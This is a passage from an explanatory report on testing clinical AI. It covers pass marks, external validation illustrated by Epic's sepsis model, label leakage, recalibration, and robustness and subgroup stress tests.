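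The products of these ratings look more exact than they are, because the ratings are opinions and a severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for finding errors in clinical AI. Liu and colleagues use the product only to decide which risks to deal with first, and they warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. In their example, an audit of software that detects hip fractures, the auditor left out the detection rating because staff could not easily have spotted most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same rating.

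Leaving out detection can change the order in which hazards rank. The risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* combines only likelihood and consequence into a rating from 1 to 5. A missed collapsed lung, with catastrophic consequences and medium likelihood, gets a 4. The contrast problem, with major consequences and the same likelihood, gets a 3, although it had the higher product in the table. The matrix is easier to apply consistently, but it gives no extra weight to a fault that could affect patients for months before anyone noticed.

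Every control needs a test in realistic conditions. TORTUS had a guardrail against users who try to manipulate the model. It worked well in simulations, but MHRA reports that it had no significant effect in real use because clinicians were not trying to manipulate the model. Human checking is also a control, and MHRA warns that it may become less thorough as people come to trust a product, so a radiologist who catches an error in the first week may miss the same error a year later.

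### Setting pass marks

Developers have to set a pass mark before they see the results. In the final draft of its machine learning guidance, ISO (2026) tells them to set acceptance criteria while they are designing the product, because test results could otherwise influence the choice. A team that hoped for a sensitivity of 0.90 and measured 0.84 can usually think of reasons why 0.84 is enough. Some of those reasons may be good, but outsiders cannot tell whether the team would have accepted them before seeing the result.

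The pass mark depends on the cases the system will handle. Suppose the X-ray software has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and checks 100,000 images a year, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. It would flag 900 of the collapsed lungs and miss 100. It would also flag 4,950 other images, so about 6% of all images would go to the top of the list.

The software looks much better when compared with current care than with perfection. It misses 100 patients a year, who wait about 15 minutes longer than before because other images move ahead of theirs. But the 900 patients it finds no longer wait four hours. On waiting times alone, even a sensitivity of 0.50 would improve on current care.

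Besides affecting waiting times, the software may make emergency doctors less careful. They often look at an image before the radiologist does, and if the software has wrongly labelled it routine, they may miss a collapsed lung they would otherwise have found. If emergency doctors in these hospitals find 85% of collapsed lungs at first sight, 0.85 is a defensible minimum sensitivity for the software. The team also needs a limit on false alarms. At a specificity of 0.80, the software would flag about 21% of all images, and patients with collapsed lungs would have to wait behind thousands of healthy people. The team might therefore cap flagged images at 8% of the total.

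Hospitals often don't know how well current care performs. Liu and colleagues point out that, outside a few screening programmes, nobody routinely measures clinicians' accuracy at particular tasks. MHRA's advisers ran into this problem with automated transcription. Some wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they could not guarantee this themselves. A hospital can measure its own baseline by having a panel re-read a sample of old X-rays.

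The baseline may also be a poor standard of truth. The MHRA describes Octopath, a product that found 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did. Molecular staining supported a high proportion of its detections. If testers had treated the pathologists' counts as the truth, they would have marked many correct detections as errors.

"No care" is the easiest comparator to beat. At a remote clinic where nobody reads X-rays overnight, software with a sensitivity of 0.60 would find six in ten collapsed lungs that would otherwise go unnoticed until morning. But its false alarms could send healthy people on long, unnecessary journeys. "No care" is also the wrong comparator if some patients would otherwise have travelled to a hospital but now stay at home because the software labelled their X-rays routine.

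Matching clinicians on average is not enough if the software makes different mistakes. Liu and colleagues show extremely obvious hip fractures that the audited system missed. A team can therefore set a separate, stricter pass mark for errors that should never happen, such as labelling a completely collapsed lung as routine.

Each pass mark must also allow for chance. Suppose the team requires the whole 95% range for sensitivity to lie above 0.85. If the software finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, the range is about 0.83 to 0.94, and the result is inconclusive. If it finds 360 of 400, the range is about 0.87 to 0.93, and it passes. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a software package that gives similar verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive, with default thresholds from the research literature. The paper notes that reporting standards for clinical AI list what a study must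 disclose but not the score a system must reach. The defaults are a useful starting point, but they cannot reflect how much harm a missed case would do at a particular hospital. The MHRA also notes that in its trials, a statistically detectable change was not always clinically important.

### What a test without failures proves

For the worst errors, the pass mark may be no failures at all. To see how much that proves, let p be the true failure rate. The chance that one random case shows no failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all show none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

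(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, or 300 failures a year in a tool used on 100,000 patients a year. The team would need 30,000 cases without a failure to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, or 10 failures a year. The 300 children's X-rays in the hazard table can show only that the age check fails less than about 1% of the time.

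The count, n, must include only cases where the failure was possible. Among 1,000 ordinary chest X-rays, about 10 show a collapsed lung. If the software finds all 10, the exact formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26% on its miss rate. The software could miss about 260 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs a year and still have a one in twenty chance of this perfect score.

The bound holds only if the test cases are drawn in the same way as future patients. Suppose staff ignore the exclusion and send images from portable machines. If these make up 20% of the total and the software fails on 5% of them, there will be 1,000 failures a year that no amount of testing on images from fixed machines would reveal. Several images of the same patient provide less evidence than the same number of images from different patients, because they are not independent. A team that finds two failures and corrects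 them cannot then apply the rule to a failure-free rerun on the same images, because it has adjusted the software to fit them.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to hazard analysis is that people can list only the failures they imagine, so the list leaves out unexpected behaviour. Even careful lists have gaps. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) re-examined a tool that plans radiotherapy automatically. Earlier expert analyses of the tool had found 68 and 290 possible failures. The team asked four language models for more and got 190 suggestions. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant items, 79 new ones remained, though experts rated only three as high-risk.

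The most serious risk was that staff might skip a manual check because they assumed the software or a colleague had done it. An earlier list had a similar entry with a different cause, so some of the novelty comes from how the team classified failures. Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the top risks plausible but had not encountered most of them in practice. The exercise shows that a second search can add risks to a list, but not how many are still missing.

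For a classifier, a team can partly avoid the problem by starting from the ways its output can fail instead of the causes. The X-ray software can wrongly label an image urgent, wrongly label it routine, or give its label late or not at all. The rule that a radiologist reads every image within six hours limits the delay whatever the cause, even one nobody thought of. A language model can give too many different harmful answers for a team to make such a short list.

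Open-ended tests can find some of the remaining failures. In the hip fracture audit, the auditor looked for common features in the system's errors and noticed that many involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then labelled every such case in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall.

This works only if the failure occurs in the test data and somebody recognises it. If a failure affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that it appears at least once in n random cases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 cases and a 95% chance in 3,000. Testers can improve the odds by seeking out unusual cases, but no existing data will contain a failure that depends on next year's scanner. When such a failure appears in use, the review process proposed by Mui and colleagues records what triggered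 it, how the system produced the risk, how it affected care and what needs to change. The hospital can then add the failure to the hazard list, with a control and a test.

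## Testing on patients from other hospitals and periods

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places or periods whose data were not used to build it. The test uses stored records with known outcomes, so it puts nobody at risk. A developer or hospital can start as soon as it has set its pass marks.

### Why a random split overstates performance

Developers usually begin with an internal test, in which they shuffle their records, train the model on perhaps 70% of them and test it on the rest. The test patients are new to the model, but they come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, with the same laboratories, equipment and record-keeping habits. A shortcut that works in the training data will therefore work in the test data too. This explains how the pneumonia classifier could do much better on new images from its own two hospitals than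 on images from Indiana.

Shuffling can also put the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose every patient has three hospital stays, and each stay is randomly assigned with a 70% chance of going into the training set. For any stay in the test set, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of the patient's other stays is in the training set. The model may then do well partly because it has already learned from that patient's long-term diagnoses and usual blood results. Keeping all of a patient's stays in the same set solves this problem, but both sets still come from the same hospitals and years.

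In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) tested a sepsis model for emergency departments on patients from a later period and from other hospitals. They trained it on 70% of their 2014–16 patients from Massachusetts General Hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.83 on the other 30%. On patients from 2016–18, the AUROC was 0.79 at the same hospital and 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 at three others. The later period seems to have mattered about as much as the change of hospital. But the later test at Massachusetts General had only 197 patients, and the 95% range for its AUROC, 0.73 to 0.85, includes the original 0.83.

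### Setting up the test

Testers can use later data from the original hospital to check whether a model still works after treatments, staff and software change. Data from a different hospital in the original period shows whether it works with other patients and working practices. Testing on later data from a different hospital is closest to what a buyer will face, but if performance drops, testers can't tell whether the hospital or the period was responsible. The test hospitals also need to cover the range of settings in the intended-use statement, so a product for all emergency departments can't be tested only in teaching hospitals.

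The model, its data processing and the threshold must all stay fixed during the test. If testers try several thresholds and report the best, part of its advantage will be luck. A hospital that wants its own threshold can choose it on one set of records and measure sensitivity and specificity on a later set. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also used separate periods at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group. They trained a commercial model on records from January to May 2023, then tested it unchanged on 198,494 hospital visits between March and August 2024.

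The sample must contain enough sick patients. To measure a sensitivity of about s to within a margin of d, at the 95% confidence level, testers need roughly

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 with a margin of error of 0.05 takes 246 patients with the disease. To find that many, the team needs about 3,500 admissions if 7% of admitted patients have the disease, and about 12,300 if 2% do.

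Adding extra sick patients to a test set saves work but distorts some results. *Development and validation of a nutrition-integrated nomogram for predicting 28-day mortality* (2026) describes a model that predicts death from sepsis. The model's external test used 60 patients who died and 60 who survived. That ratio affects the positive predictive value, though not the AUROC. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would have a positive predictive value of 0.80 in such a sample, but 0.31 in a hospital where one patient in ten dies.

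Finally, the team has to decide what counts as a case and when it begins. For a collapsed lung, a panel of radiologists can re-read the X-ray. No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, which is one reason people disagree about the most thoroughly examined risk score in American hospitals.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Epic, which sells software for electronic health records, released its original sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

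In 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Both the place and the period were new to the model. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the study's sensitivity as 33% and its specificity as 83% at a threshold of 6. For every 1,000 admissions, that gives:

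| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alarm | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of its alarms was correct. Most of the patients with sepsis it caught were already getting treatment. Across the whole study, it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 admissions. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

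Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that, without the model, staff might have missed the 183 patients.

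Tuning the threshold can reduce false alarms or missed cases, but not both. With a higher threshold, the model would miss more than 47 of the 70 patients with sepsis, and with a lower one, it would raise more than 158 false alarms. The AUROC covers every threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain why the AUROC was 0.63 instead of at least 0.76.

### What counts as sepsis

The definition of sepsis may explain part of the gap. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh argued that hospitals bill differently, and that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict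 which cases doctors would recognise and when. He accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition. Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes when they studied the original model, and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition by applying three definitions to the same patients and the same scores from Epic's revised model.

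| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

A vendor could report 0.94 and a critic 0.85 without either making a mistake. Testers therefore need to name the main definition in advance and report the others alongside it.

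Sepsis-3 counts only patients who had a fluid sample sent for culture and received antibiotics. It leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, who would have gained most from a warning. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* (2026) describes a more careful approach, in which a specialist team confirmed suspected cases within hours. The team screened everyone admitted to intensive care, but elsewhere it reviewed only patients whom a doctor, a test or an automatic alert had already flagged.

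The official onset may also come too late to be a useful target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. If those eight cases are typical, many of its correct alarms would come after treatment should have begun.

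### Inputs that reveal what doctors suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. A patient who has just been put on antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, so this input makes the model look accurate, but the doctor learns nothing from the alarm. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer reaches the model through its inputs.

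Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024). They scored the original model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
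| Also before any order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUROC is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria, so the usual way of testing counts many predictions as correct even though they come too late to help.

Leakage causes only part of the drop. Early in a stay, the record also contains less information of any kind. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the shortage of early data could account for more than half of that decline. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests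 that the inputs to Epic's model may unintentionally encode doctors' suspicions.

According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests such a benefit. In that study, by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider it prone to bias, because it relied on billing codes and because staff who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases.

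A missing test result can also leak information. Prasad and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose developers replaced every missing value with −9,999. If a doctor does not suspect sepsis and so orders no lactate test, the model treats the missing value as a sign of low risk, and the low score reassures her. To avoid this, Prasad and colleagues used only information available when patients arrive, such as vital signs, medical history and the answers to three short questions.

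Timing errors can have the same effect. If a nurse takes blood at 8:00 and the result arrives at 9:00, a database that files the result under 8:00 gives it to the model an hour before it would be available on the ward. Testers can check for leakage by rebuilding a sample of records as they stood at the time of each prediction and repeating the comparison in the table above.

### Results at other hospitals

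Later tests of the original model were also disappointing, which suggests that the first hospital was not an exception. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, found a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

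The largest test covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. Patel and colleagues obtained the AUROC for each hospital, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis. At the other seven, where the rate was between 4% and 8.2%, the AUROC had little relation to the rate. A hospital with a low sepsis rate therefore can't assume the model will work well there.

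Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and got an average AUROC of 0.65. This average leaves out the study by Cull and colleagues, which would have raised it. Epic's other models had mixed results in outside tests. Its end-of-life model got 0.76, compared with the company's figure of 0.89, but its general deterioration score got 0.79, almost the same as the company's 0.80.

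### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and uses the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

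Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the new version at three hospitals around Boston without retraining it (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

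| Study | Retrained locally | AUROC per hospital stay | AUROC per prediction | Positive predictive value per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) | 13–26% at 60% sensitivity |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 11% at 82% sensitivity |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 14.5% at 62% sensitivity |

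The two AUROC columns measure different things. Tuttle and colleagues first gave each stay one score, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave six false alarms for each correct one. They then checked, hour by hour, whether patients with higher scores were more likely to develop sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alarm sounds. This gave 24 false alarms for each correct one.

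Length of stay helps explain the gap. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores, while a full eight-hour window contains 32. Even random scores that crossed the threshold 2% of the time would seem to predict sepsis, because they would flag 32% of stays with 19 scores and 48% of full windows.

Wong, Dutta and their colleagues got better results per prediction than Tuttle's team. Local retraining may have helped. Pooling predictions from all hours probably also improved their results, because the model gave higher scores soon after patients arrived, when sepsis most often begins.

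Leakage seems to be a smaller problem in the revised model. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant decline when they counted only predictions made before treatment. But when they counted only those made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

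Hospitals often mute repeat alarms, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A validation should therefore include the muting rule the hospital plans to use.

### Calibration and local recalibration

A model can rank patients well by risk at a new hospital and still misjudge how high their risks are. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis in adult primary care* (2022) reports a test on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The model ranked patients well (AUROC 0.84), but 1.5 times as many had sepsis as it predicted.

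The simplest repair, recalibration, leaves the model alone and adjusts its output:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old)

Here a moves all predictions up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. A computer chooses the two values that best fit recent local outcomes. In the earlier heart example, prevalence fell from 20% to 2%, so the odds of having the disorder fell from 0.25 to about 0.02. If sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same at both clinics, b is 1 and a is about −2.5. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes about 7.5%.

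Recalibration with a positive b keeps every patient in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. It can correct exaggerated risks, but it can't fix a model that separates sick patients from healthy ones poorly. If a model's AUROC is 0.5, recalibration would correctly give everyone the same average risk, which doesn't help decide whom to treat.

Retraining can improve the ranking as well, but it produces a new model that needs its own test on later patients. It is uncertain how much retraining helps Epic's revised model, because all four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues had retrained it, so they could not measure how it would have performed without retraining. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 without retraining, not far below the 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, though the patients and methods differed.

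Retraining does not guarantee good calibration either. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from their retrained model does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average error was 5 percentage points in a population where 2.9% of patients had sepsis.

### Signs of a weak validation

A threshold that testers chose after seeing the results is a warning sign. Wong and colleagues set theirs at the score that gave 60% sensitivity at each site, which was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. This is a fair way to compare false alarms between sites, but it means they chose the 60% figure rather than measured it. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases.

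Exclusions can remove the patients a model handles worst. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because early scores without one are unreliable. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases. The exclusion is reasonable because a warning has little time to help someone who already has sepsis on arrival, but the 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases a hospital can expect the software to catch.

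Excluding patients because of what happens to them later is harder to defend. *Predictive model for daily risk alerts in sepsis patients in the ICU* (2025) describes a test limited to patients who spent at least five days in intensive care. On the first day, nobody knows who those patients will be, and the rule leaves out everyone who died or recovered quickly.

The recorded outcome may be unreliable if doctors' responses to the model affect it. Suppose a model raises alarms for 120 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. The alarms prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for many of the others. Ten of these have organ failure for a different reason, and now meet the Sepsis-3 definition because the cultures and antibiotics count as evidence of suspected infection. The positive predictive value rises from 17% to 25%, although the model has not improved. The value can also be too low, because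 if an alarm leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient may never meet the definition and will count as a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results could have been inflated because staff at all four sites saw the alerts. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and point out that staff were already used to alerts from the old one. But those old alerts may also have influenced the earlier rates. Dutta, Tuttle and their colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the new model's scores from the staff treating the patients.

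## Stress tests with altered, unusual and subgroup cases

External validation measures how a model performs on the patients the test hospitals treated, so it may include few rare conditions or unusual inputs. Testers can stress-test a risk score or an image classifier by altering inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, splitting the results by type of patient, and submitting cases unlike anything in the training data.

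Many developers skip this step. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of the models. The most common evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, found for 33.3%, but this proves little if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% had results from external sites and 5.9% had results on shifted data. The paper mainly proposes better tests and is not a systematic review, so these percentages describe the selected models rather than the whole field.

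### Altering inputs that should not matter

Testers run the model on stored cases, alter the inputs, run it again and count the patients whose label changes:

flip rate = patients whose label changes ÷ patients tested

Suppose a team saves 1,000 X-rays in a compressed file format and the model's labels for 30 of them change, a flip rate of 3%. If 15 labels went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though 30 patients got a different answer. A small drop in accuracy can also hide a larger number of flips. *A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* reports that noise, blur and changes in brightness lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.5% to 94.1%. At least 1.4% of the labels must have changed, but the true share could be several times higher.

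The alterations should be ones that the hospital is likely to meet. Xian and colleagues contrast this approach with tests from security research, which search for any small change that breaks a model, whether or not it could happen on a ward. Their sample specification for software that drafts MRI reports covers scanners from the four largest makers, differences in contrast and resolution, cropped images and common imaging faults. A plan for a risk score and an X-ray classifier might look like this:

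| Change | Risk score | X-ray classifier | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Vary each blood result within the laboratory's margin of error | Add grain or slight blur | Same label |
| Equipment | Use results from a second analyser | Use images of the same patients from a second machine, or imitate its contrast | Same label |
| File format | Send the same values in other units, correctly marked | Compress or convert the file | Same label |
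| Missing data | Delete the lactate result | Crop the edge of the image | Similar label, or a warning that data are missing |

Tests with missing data need a separate pass mark because a model's answer may reasonably change when its most useful blood test is removed. A changed label is also not an error if strong noise has hidden a small collapsed lung, so a radiologist has to re-read a sample of the altered images and confirm that the finding is still visible. Testers can also strengthen an alteration in steps, note the level at which the flip rate (the share of answers that change) passes the limit, and compare that level with the variation they measure in their own hospital.

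### The RISED framework

RISED, the software package by Bellibatlu and colleagues that gives verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive, is named after its five checks. Reliability is the average flip rate over a set of alterations, with a default limit of 5%. Inclusivity is the gap in AUROC between the best and worst patient groups, with a limit of 0.05. Sensitivity, used here in an unusual sense, is the share of patients whose label changes when the threshold moves from 0.5 to any value between 0.1 and 0.9, with a limit of 10%. Equity compares predictions with a separate measure of medical need and does not count towards the verdict. Deployability covers speed and the consistency of explanations.

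Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to one synthetic dataset and six real ones.

| Dataset and outcome | Patients tested | AUROC | Flip rate | AUROC gap between groups | Labels changed by moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients, adverse event | 2,000 | 0.961 | 6.4% (fail) | 0.059 (inconclusive) | 19.9% (fail) |
| UCI Heart Disease | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8% (inconclusive) | 0.118 (inconclusive) | 34.4% (fail) |
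| Diabetes 130, hospital readmission | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04% (pass) | 0.262 (fail) | 49.1% (fail) |
| NHIS 2024, heart disease | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1% (pass) | 0.328 (fail) | 22.5% (fail) |
| NHIS 2023, diabetes | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7% (pass) | 0.183 (fail) | 32.5% (fail) |
| NHANES 2021–2023, diabetes | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7% (pass) | 0.075 (inconclusive) | 9.8% (inconclusive) |
| BRFSS 2024, heart disease | 8,978 | 0.767 | 3.6% (pass) | 0.233 (fail) | 64.2% (fail) |

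The table shows that a model with a high AUROC can still produce unstable labels. On the synthetic data, noise at the 10% level flipped 10.1% of labels. Two other types of model had nearly the same AUROC on the same patients but lower average flip rates, at 1.9% and 2.7% compared with 6.4%. A developer with several equally accurate models can use the flip rate to choose between them. The table does not describe products in use, because the team trained all of the models itself and the last four datasets are US health surveys.

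A low flip rate does not always mean that a model works well. The least accurate model in the table has the lowest flip rate, probably because hardly any patients in that dataset scored near the threshold of 0.5. A model that never flags anyone has a flip rate of zero. Testers should measure flips at the threshold the hospital will use and check that the model flags a reasonable number of patients there.

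Few hospitals would move a threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, so the threshold results are less worrying than they look. On the synthetic data, a move of 0.05 in either direction changed no more than 2% of labels. The 2024 BRFSS survey had dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol, and without these two strong predictors the model gave many patients middling scores. This result is more relevant in practice, because a hospital that stops recording a measurement could have the same problem.

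### Splitting the results by group

Suppose a classifier is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 95%. Forty of the patients have metal implants, and the classifier is right about only 24 of them, or 60%. Among the other 960 it is right about 926, or 96%. There are too few patients with implants for these errors to lower the overall accuracy much.

A group of 40 patients is also too small to give a precise estimate of accuracy. The 95% range for 24 correct answers out of 40 runs from about 45% to 74%, so the classifier could be little better than a coin toss for these patients or right about nearly three in four. Its sensitivity in the group is even less certain. If 10 of the 40 are sick and the classifier finds five, the 95% range for sensitivity runs from about 24% to 76%.

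RISED's results show the same difficulty. In the NHIS 2024 data, the gap of 0.328 depended partly on two ethnic groups with about 14 and 26 test patients. Without them it was 0.221, which still fails. A gap between the best and worst groups also tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the model works equally well for all of them, since results from small samples vary more. If the model works equally well for 20 groups and testers make 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy is to name the main groups in advance and check any surprising result on new patients.

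The obvious subgroups to test first are those defined by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and equipment. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models wrongly reported no disease more often in patients from under-served groups, and more often still where two disadvantages overlapped, as in Hispanic women. Such an error can make a sick person wait longer for care.

Other groups have no label in the data. A dataset may record "lung lesion" without separating large, obvious tumours from small, faint ones, and a model can do well on the label overall while missing the type that matters most. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification in 2020, and found relative performance differences of more than 20% on clinically important subsets of medical images. These subsets often differ in severity. The foot ulcer classifier had an overall accuracy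 of 95.5%, but it missed 10.3% of severe ischaemia (poor blood supply) cases and 8.9% of severe infections, the two highest miss rates of any category.

Specialists can find hidden subtypes by relabelling a sample in more detail or, as in the hip fracture audit, by looking for common features among the errors. Software can also group similar cases without predefined categories. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) sorts X-rays by their frequency spectrum, roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail. Across three diseases and three datasets, the AUROC in the outlying groups differed from the overall figure by 0.103 on average and was usually lower. Two established detection methods found groups with average differences of 0.077 and 0.053. These groups are only possible subtypes, and a clinician still has to work out what the cases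 in each one have in common.

A hospital can also collect hard cases deliberately. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge Dataset*, assembled 410 chest X-rays at a Canadian hospital group, about 1% of a year's total. The dataset included 250 random images and smaller sets of poor-quality images, critical findings, unusual findings, single findings and images with misleading features. A commercial model's sensitivity was 20.7% below the figure its developer reported. The shortfall was 43.4% for critical findings and 45.9% for unusual ones, but there were only 20 unusual cases, so the range for that last figure was wide (23.1% to 68.7%).

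Sanayei and colleagues also calculated how many cases each category needs. If the expected sensitivity is 0.95 and the hospital will accept no less than 0.80, 37 abnormal images give an 80% chance of a clear result. Raising the minimum to 0.90 increases the number of images needed to 203. Results from such a set show where a model fails, but they can't be used to estimate its overall error rate, because hard cases are far more common in the set than on the ward.

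### Does the system notice an unfamiliar case?

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which developers gave their radiology model an artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped object. The model confidently identified the object as a prosthesis, the closest thing it had learned. A safer system would have declined to answer or passed the image to a radiologist.

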